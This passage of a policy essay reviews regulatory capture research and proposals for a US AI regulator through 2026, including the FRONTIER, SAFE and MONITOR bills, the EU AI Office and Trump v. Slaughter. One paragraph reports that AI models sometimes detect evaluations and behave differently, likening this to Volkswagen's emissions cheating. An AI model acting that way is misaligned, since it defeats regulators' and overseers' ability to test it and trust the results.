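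According to Carrigan, separating two jobs makes most sense when they conflict but seldom depend on each other. If the jobs depend on each other, the new agencies need another way to get what the jobs used to share. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, for example, it gave the safety regulators their own research office.

Eric Biber, a legal scholar, considered less drastic remedies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency with several goals will neglect those that are both hard to measure and in conflict with its main one. Splitting the agency does not remove the conflict, because it will continue between the two new agencies. Congress can instead leave the agency whole and have a second one monitor it. The weaker version lets the second agency comment publicly, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does on other agencies' environmental impact statements.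 The stronger version lets it block a decision, as the EPA can do when the Army Corps of Engineers permits someone to fill a wetland.

An agency can ignore a watchdog that only makes recommendations, but a watchdog with a veto may be too cautious, since others bear the harm when it blocks something. The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. It has still been useful, probably because its findings get so much attention after a crash.

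### Looking for capture in the data

In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two meanings of capture. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that control them. The broad sense covers any influence of special interests on government intervention, so researchers who use it will find more capture. In the research he surveyed, Dal Bó found much more theory than evidence about what causes capture and how much harm it does.

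One of the better comparisons is between American states that elect their utility regulators and those where the governor appoints them. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) found that households paid less for electricity where voters chose the regulators. They reasoned that few people pick a governor because of electricity prices, so an appointed regulator can favor the utilities without losing the governor many votes. But states that elect regulators may differ in other ways, and low prices may not serve the public if they leave too little money for maintenance.

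Carpenter and Moss would not accept this as proof of capture. It is some evidence that appointed regulators favor the utilities, but it does not show that the utilities deliberately caused this. Most large comparisons have this problem, because evidence of intent is in letters and minutes that nobody has collected for hundreds of agencies. Scholars can therefore sometimes show that one agency was captured, but they have no good estimate of how common capture is.

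Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) had already shown that approval times alone can give reasonable grounds to suspect capture where there is none. It models a regulator that approves new drugs. The regulator knows less about unfamiliar companies, so it takes longer over their applications. It also feels less pressure from patients to approve the tenth drug for a disease than the first. Established firms and early entrants therefore get faster approvals even though nobody has captured the regulator.

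### Staff who move between regulator and industry

People often see the "revolving door," the movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, as a sign of capture, because an official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. But companies may want to hire the officials who know the rules best, which gives officials a reason to become good at enforcing them. Regulators can also gain expertise by hiring from industry, as the steamboat board of 1852 did.

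Dal Bó's review found mixed evidence. An early study by the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen (1986) found modest effects on votes at the Federal Communications Commission. Members who had come from the industry were somewhat more likely to support it, and members who later took industry jobs supported it more often toward the end of their terms. The sample was small because the commission had few members at a time.

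Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and 284 of their accounting cases. They measured toughness by how much money the commission recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher than those who did not, though the study found some sign of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. It covers only cases that went to court, so it would miss any that an official had quietly dropped.

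David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used online résumés to trace the careers of about 35,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More people moved between regulators and the private sector, in both directions, when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks were hiring expertise that strict rules had made more valuable, since a bank paying for favors would be unlikely to hire from a regulator that was treating it strictly. But the résumés don't record the decisions people made in those jobs.

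Patent examiners appear to favor prospective employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and that other inventors cited those patents less often. Examiners were also more generous to firms near where they had gone to college, where they might have wanted to work. That makes it harder to argue that the favored firms simply had better applications.

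The difference may depend on what a future employer can see. A lawyer who wins a big case against a company shows defense firms a skill they want. When a patent examiner is lenient, the firm that benefits can easily tell, though the public hardly can. A ban on later industry jobs would probably do more good at the patent office than at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where it could drive away some of the best lawyers.

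### The 2024 search for AI precedents

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the first systematic search for agencies that might be useful precedents for regulating advanced AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues scored US federal agencies on five measures:

- how many terms in an agency's regulations impose a restriction
- what share of its employees have a doctorate
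- how heavily it has fined companies now in the S&P 500 since 2000
- how often its regulations use terms about assessing risk
- how often they use terms about assessing uncertainty

Financial regulators took the five places behind the Environmental Protection Agency. Several agencies from the earlier sections also ranked in the top 5 percent overall. Their percentiles were:

| Agency | Restrictions | Doctorates | Fines | Risk | Uncertainty | Overall |
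|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's commercial space office | 75 | no data | no data | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Federal Communications Commission | 99 | 89 | 82 | 75 | 0 | 96 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 98 | no data | 78 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| Coast Guard | 100 | no data | 40 | 87 | 0 | 96 |

Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought the space office's launch rules and the safety rules for the Energy Department's nuclear facilities were especially relevant to AI. They also interviewed five experts, whose intuitions largely matched the results.

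Three of the five measures count words, which is a crude way to find out what an agency does. The Food and Drug Administration's highest-scoring regulation was about food labels, and the agency scored zero on uncertainty, even though deciding whether a new drug is safe enough is a classic decision under uncertainty. The commercial space office's high rank is based on only three measures. The fines measure excludes penalties on companies outside the S&P 500.

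The researchers also tried a sixth measure, attention to very unlikely but extremely harmful disasters, but dropped it because counting words gave no valid results. The omission is serious because such disasters are a large part of the case for regulating advanced AI.

The search covered only the United States, because most leading AI companies are American and the researchers lacked the time and resources to include Britain and the European Union. It therefore left out Britain's embryo authority, one of the more successful purpose-built regulators. The researchers also scored agencies on regulations in force, which ruled out abolished agencies such as the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Atomic Energy Commission. The list therefore favors survivors, much as Kaufman's did.

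Finally, none of the five measures shows whether an agency worked. An agency could write thousands of restrictions, employ hundreds of people with doctorates and still fail to prevent accidents. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the scores as a way to choose which agencies to study next, and warn against treating them as a definitive ranking or an endorsement.

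## Proposals for an AI regulator, 2014 to 2026

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), by the law professor Ryan Calo, was the first well-known proposal for an American AI regulator. It called for a small expert body to advise agencies, courts and legislatures. The body would not write rules for robots, at least at first, so companies would have had little reason to capture it. Calo argued that many agencies faced similar questions about robots but few employed people who could answer them. When drivers complained that their Toyotas were speeding up on their own, for example, the Transportation Department had to ask NASA to examine the electronics.

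Later proposals gave the agency more power. In 2016, the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed that an agency certify AI systems as safe but let companies sell uncertified ones. A company would pay for harm from a certified system only if the company had been careless, but would pay for harm from an uncertified system regardless. Like Shavell, Scherer wanted regulation and liability to work together.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would classify algorithms, set standards for them, and require approval before the most dangerous ones went on sale. Tutt thought complex algorithms resembled drugs, because even experts struggle to predict their effects or trace a harm back to its cause.

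### Altman's license

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain level of capability. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticizes the industry, also supported a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would outmaneuver an agency that didn't have enough money and scientists.

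Critics suspected that Altman wanted a license his smaller rivals could not get. The suspicion was reasonable, since truckers and airlines had obtained that kind of protection in the 1930s. But Altman said the rules should spare small companies, and he later stopped asking for a license. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may simply have been following a change in politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic shift after 2023, as the federal government began to worry that regulation would slow AI down.

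Most of the Senate plans that followed the 2023 hearing would have created an independent body. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one to license advanced models, with rules against conflicts of interest among its staff. Michael Bennet wanted a five-member commission for digital platforms, including those that use AI, and Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another to license the largest platforms. None of these plans became law.

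In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a new bill that would instead have put a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department. The program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The main bills of 2026 also use an existing department, but it is Commerce rather than Energy.

### The center in the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department already has a small center that tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had no power to make a company hand over a model, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration has started calling AI "super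 intelligence." Many people still use the old initials.

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center in 2024. The Atomic Energy Commission's supposedly underfunded regulators had roughly $340 million in 1974, in 2024 dollars. The center only tested models and wrote voluntary guidance, so it needed less money than a licensing agency would. But several of the 2026 proposals would use it as the basis for a regulator.

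Its leadership has been unstable too. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a "tiny" division that in November 2026 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

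This arrangement makes it hard to tell whether White House control is weakening safety. If the center finds a model dangerous and the White House disagrees, outsiders may never learn of it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, a published order sets out the White House's role in reviewing rules.

The center also has conflicting missions. In 2025 the Commerce Department told it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The department has a legal duty to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. An official there who blocked a leading company's model would work against one of the department's main purposes.

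In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A statute would probably help the center last, as Lewis's study of agency closures suggests, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

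*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release would bind companies only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. This is a good argument, although five companies can still release many models for the government to test.

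The White House has been regulating AI without a statute. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In early December the force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reports that six companies had agreed to do so. The arrangement was set up quickly, and this president or the next could end it just as quickly.

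### The July version of FRONTIER

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from fraud to data centers and would have let the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

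The part on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on July 23, 2026, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The details below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Lori Trahan's office and apply only to the July version.

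The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would all have to publish a report on each model's abilities and risks. A company with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and have someone audit it every year. The strictest duties began at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The regulator could raise these thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That could become a problem if companies learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

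The bill would require each of the largest companies to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the company was controlling catastrophic risk. It defined such a risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the bill, precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. A private body would therefore decide whether commercial and scientific benefits justified some chance of mass death.

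The developer would also choose its verifier, presumably from several competing for its business. Steamboat captains in the 1840s used a similar choice to find lenient inspectors. The bill had some protection against this. The government would license the verifiers and give them access to unredacted records, and congressional auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

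Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so consecutive orders could restrict a model for about four and a half months without a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would limit the White House's freedom to improvise emergency restrictions.

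Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. That is less than 4 percent of the development spending that put a company in the top tier. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The regulator itself got much less attention. In July critics complained that the bill created its office in one line and gave it no money. The official summary supports them, since it introduces a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in the list of definitions and describes no funding or special powers to hire experts in any of its nine sections. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including rules for licensing verifiers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has an experienced staff, has just missed an 18-month deadline for its own rules.

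The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, apparently without a Senate vote. In 1974 senators refused to create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unless they could confirm its members. On the other hand, the summary lists no duty to promote AI. It doesn't mention a sunset clause either.

### A bill from a developer

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop. The Next Web reported that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed and would have required the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that overrode state laws,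 because the wording was not precise enough.

Legislators have reason to be careful with Anthropic's draft, because a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted the law that created the Civil Aeronautics Board. The draft is not by itself evidence of regulatory capture, since companies often propose laws, Anthropic's has not passed, and the bills that members of Congress put forward in the following weeks were much stricter.

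### The bills in December

On November 19 Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act. It set a minimum for state laws to build on rather than overriding those laws, which answered Bullock's main objection to the June draft. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision also added catastrophic risk from "recursive self-improvement," meaning AI that develops more powerful AI, to the risks it covers. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

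Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released draft text for the SAFE AI Act on December 2, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

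| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests models | Power to stop a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days | Mostly blocked for frontier safety |
| FRONTIER, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Allowed |
| MONITOR | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Allowed |
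| SAFE, draft | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block release | Allowed |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the December proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR is a true licensing system like the one Altman described in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

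SAFE would intervene most deeply in the companies' work. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would also be liable if a model harmed a third party by doing something unintended. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved or how much the company put into developing them, and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

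SAFE avoids the main weakness of private verifiers, because the people who test a model would not depend on its developer for their fees. But it would need far more government staff than the other bills, and CAISI is tiny. Government inspectors can also miss serious problems, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the hole in the reactor lid. If Congress passed SAFE without enough funding, the evaluators might have to accept the companies' own results, which would make the law much weaker than it appeared.

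Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues, who want strong regulation, consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The emergency power covers part of the gap, and the delay would be easier to defend if CAISI spent the time hiring.

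Funding may matter more than any of these differences. The sponsors' public statements focus on what companies must do. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, proposes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and outside checks, but does not mention a budget or pay high enough to compete with AI companies. Beyer was still asking for suggestions on the text, so both could still be added.

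None of these bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again.

### A ban and a new department

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argued that this second ban would criminalize AI that people already use.

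A separate department would not have the Commerce Department's duty to promote business, and it could put an official responsible for AI in the cabinet. But the president can fire a cabinet secretary at will, so the department would be no more independent than an office in Commerce. It would probably also take much longer to set up. The department's first job would be to enforce a ban, which requires a definition of superintelligence that inspectors can apply. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research worked partly because scientists could check compliance by counting days.

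The Senate had two other AI proposals at the time, a safety bill from Hawley and an AI "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana. Senators did not expect any of the three to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Europe's AI Office

The European Union already has a dedicated regulator for advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. Under the AI Act, which became law that year, the office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. National authorities handle most other uses of AI.

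A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the July FRONTIER threshold. It must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't need a license, but the AI Office can demand documents and test the model, and the Commission can order the company to restrict the model or take it off the European market.

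The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, about four times the ordinary penalties for a year-long violation under the July FRONTIER bill. The AI Act delayed these fines until August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began, so little is known about how the Commission will use them.

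The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but only some work on the safety of advanced models. Others support European AI research and encourage businesses to use AI, so the office has conflicting missions, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission did. The European Commission, which includes the office, also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. If the United States objects to a fine on an American company, the Commission will have to weigh the fine against the risk of tariffs.

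The office has one outside check, a panel of independent scientists that can formally alert it to a dangerous model. Like the National Transportation Safety Board, the panel cannot make a regulator act, but the office would be embarrassed if it ignored a warning and something later went wrong.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The 2023 plans assumed that Congress could protect an AI regulator from the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct, although the law allowed a president to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court had upheld that provision in 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a member of the same commission, and Congress relied on the ruling for decades when it designed independent commissions.

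Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump. The government had argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. An AI commission would write rules, investigate companies and seek penalties, as the Federal Trade Commission does. Congress could still write the traditional protection against dismissal into the AI commission's statute, but the president could ignore it.

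The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently and did not let Trump dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors. In an order the year before, the Court had called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks. An AI commission could hardly claim the same history. Congress might try to copy the Federal Reserve's structure, perhaps by letting AI developers own part of the agency, as banks own shares in the regional reserve banks, but that would make it easier for the industry to capture the agency.

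Congress can still create a commission with several members, fixed terms and seats for both parties. But a president can now dismiss the opposition's members, as Trump did with both Democrats at the Federal Trade Commission. That removes much of a commission's advantage over a Commerce Department office, which is simpler to run and quicker to create.

How much protection from dismissal matters depends on who is pressuring the regulator. The Civil Aeronautics Board had that protection and still served the airlines for decades. The protection would matter much more if a White House that wanted to stay ahead of China pressed an AI regulator to approve a dangerous model.

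Congress could still adopt other protections, such as requiring the regulator to publish its test results and explain any decision to overrule its own experts. It could also let officials outside the federal government enforce the law. The July FRONTIER bill would have allowed state attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss, to receive incident reports and sue for penalties if they opted in. Courts could still review the regulator's orders.

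California may go further. In November a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. The president could not remove the leaders of a state regulator, and all three of the main December proposals in Congress would allow one.

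## Whether the precedents apply to AI

Writers on AI have drawn lessons from several of these agencies, and they often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy. Most are about the invention of the bomb, rivalry between countries or international agreements. A newer group looks at domestic safety regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on these regulators' methods.

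Critics reply that AI is software with countless uses, that private companies developed it, and that people still disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, because it helps to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but justifying a copy of an existing agency also requires showing that whatever made the agency work exists in AI.

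### Electricity or atomic energy

The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues against a single AI agency. If a government had created a Department of Electricity in 1900 to write the rules for houses, telephones, toys and toasters, the job would have been impossible. Governments instead put wiring rules in building codes and toaster rules in product safety law. Atomic energy did get a single agency, and the article says many energy analysts blame that centralization for the later slowdown in licensing reactors. AI has at least as many uses as electricity, so the article argues that existing regulators should handle each use. Wheeler, writing for Brookings, made a similar argument and compared regulating the technology itself to regulating the wind.

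Electricity had dedicated regulators too, which weakens the comparison. New York and Wisconsin put electric utilities under state commissions in 1907, most other states followed, and Congress created the Federal Power Commission in 1920. These bodies oversaw the companies that produced and delivered power, and left appliances to others. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't control every use of radiation either, since states regulated X-ray machines. Both histories are consistent with having one regulator oversee production and many others oversee uses.

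The bills aimed at frontier models, like reactor licensing, cover a few companies at one stage of production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pointed out that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. A government can have both special rules for frontier models and rules for particular uses, an approach that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, supports.

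The comparison with reactors is limited because a model's danger depends partly on its users. Current from a nuclear plant is no more dangerous than current from a coal plant, so a nuclear regulator can ignore what customers do with it. A frontier regulator could test whether a model helps people make weapons, but it would be a poor judge of whether a bank's use of the same model is unfair to borrowers. The electricity argument is a good reason to leave lending to banking regulators, though it doesn't establish who should require the weapons tests.

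### One expert agency

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw the opposite lesson from the Atomic Energy Commission. They think the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, with its single federal regulator, helped the United States lead safely in nuclear technology. They want similarly clear, centralized rules for AI that encourage commercial development.

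The commission's safety record offers limited support for creating a single AI regulator. Subsidies and the cap on liability also helped the industry grow, so its growth was only partly due to having a single regulator. An AI agency told to encourage commercial development would also have the commission's conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it from the start.

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that expert agencies have succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI is harder to oversee because its behavior emerges from training and nobody can check it against a design. The paper favors consolidated authority, licensing, the power to intervene quickly, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software stays within set limits. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave in general,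 so for now a regulator would have to rely on tests.

### Approving AI like a drug

Drug regulators rely on tests too, because nobody can reliably predict from a molecule's structure whether it will cure a disease. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a possible model but takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

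The FDA's main strength is that companies cannot market a new drug until it approves the drug, which gives them a strong reason to supply evidence. After approval the agency can still monitor side effects and seek recalls, but AI Now finds that the agency has much less power by then. Congress introduced these requirements after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine poisoned more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, it also required evidence that drugs work.

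An approval system needs an agreed test. For a new drug, the FDA and the drug's maker settle on an "end point," such as how long patients live, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as whether a tumor shrinks. The agency then weighs the benefits against the harms. This work is expensive. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, about 17 times the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 budget, though the FDA also regulates food and medical devices.

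AI Now also values the knowledge that drug regulation produces. Companies had little reason to study how their drugs worked until the government demanded evidence. Doctors and insurers can use that evidence to reject a poor drug that regulators approved. AI has few such independent checks, and the people it affects often don't choose it, as when an employer uses it to screen applicants.

The drug model suits AI products with a definite purpose. By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). A program that looks for tumors in scans has an obvious end point, but a general model does not, because nobody knows everything people will use it for. AI Now therefore suggests that methods for controlling risk to the whole financial system may suit general models better.

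*Certified Safe* is more favorable to requiring approval for frontier models, but it recommends several preparations first. In a 2024 paper, Daniel Carpenter, who studies regulatory capture, and Carson Ezell argued that a simple version of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are uncertain.

The missing end point matters less if the regulator looks only for catastrophic dangers. It doesn't need to list every legitimate use of a model to check whether the model gives a novice real help in making a virus. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act also called for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and there is no agreed way to measure the benefits of a general model.

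Unlike drugs, AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and an AI regulator would also need evidence of how models behave in real use.

Approval at the point of sale would come too late for some dangers, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Reactor licensing is a better precedent for those dangers than drug approval, because a company needs a permit before it starts to build a reactor.

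### Money, staff and capture

By Stigler's reasoning, AI developers should find it easy to organize and capture a regulator, because they are few and rich and have a great deal at stake. They also have the data and many of the experts that a regulator would need. The AI Now Institute adds that testing large models takes cloud computing, and the main American suppliers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) sell AI products that the regulator would oversee.

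AI companies are spending more on politics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), though it also lobbies on many issues besides AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes election groups, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them.

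Evidence that companies lobbied doesn't prove they succeeded, and the risk to a regulator depends on what they want. The airlines of the 1930s wanted a regulator strong enough to keep newcomers out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes different requests from AI companies: OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. An AI agency is therefore probably in more danger of corrosive capture, the weakening of its rules, than of being used to keep out newcomers.

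AI companies disagree about regulation, which gives a regulator some room to act. POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, so the head of one AI safety group overstated the case in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that its subjects included AI safety standards. Public attention also helps, because in Weingast's model producers dominate an agency while voters ignore it. Voters are paying attention to AI now, but they may not be ten years after an agency opens.

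Licensing could protect the leading developers from rivals. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that only large developers may be able to afford heavy compliance costs, and suggests lighter requirements for less capable models and grants for academic and nonprofit developers.

The size of the handicap depends on which companies the law covers. Suppose compliance costs $20 million over three years. That is 2 percent of spending for a company that has just reached the July FRONTIER bill's $1 billion threshold, and 0.2 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Even 2 percent is unlikely to stop a company that can raise $1 billion. Delay could hurt more, since a young company may have nothing else to sell while it waits.

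A license that depends only on safety gives incumbents far fewer grounds for opposing new competitors than the old test of public need for truckers and airlines did, although incumbents could still lobby for a safety standard that only they can meet. *Law Proofing the Future* would rely on general law instead, but Glaeser and Shleifer's history suggests that rich companies can get their way in court too.

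Staffing may be the bigger weakness. AI Now observes that agencies pay less than industry, and the gap is unusually wide in AI. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while leading developers advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus stock. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) warns that the companies are also drawing professors and students away from universities, where a regulator might look for independent experts.

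The government's AI testing center has had trouble keeping even a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). He gave no public reason, so his departure is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

Evidence on the revolving door is more reassuring. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former officials, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. However, chief AI officers mainly manage their own agencies' use of AI, and developers would have more reason to court an official who could block a model.

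Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. Congress could help by exempting an AI regulator from the normal pay scale, as it has done for bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Rules that take years

Rules for older technologies often took years. Airlines had about seven years after the Cerritos collision to install collision-warning devices, and the NRC's current overhaul is taking more than 18 months. If a developer releases a model every four months, it will release four while a regulator spends 18 months writing a rule. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that rulemaking now involves so much procedure that agencies avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, which makes them less accountable.

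How much the delay matters depends on the rule. A duty to report serious accidents or protect models from theft can stay useful through many generations of models, but a threshold based on computing power goes out of date quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is well below the July FRONTIER threshold.

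Regulators can also act without writing a new rule, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. The emergency orders in the AI bills would similarly let the government respond quickly to a danger, but only after its staff noticed it.

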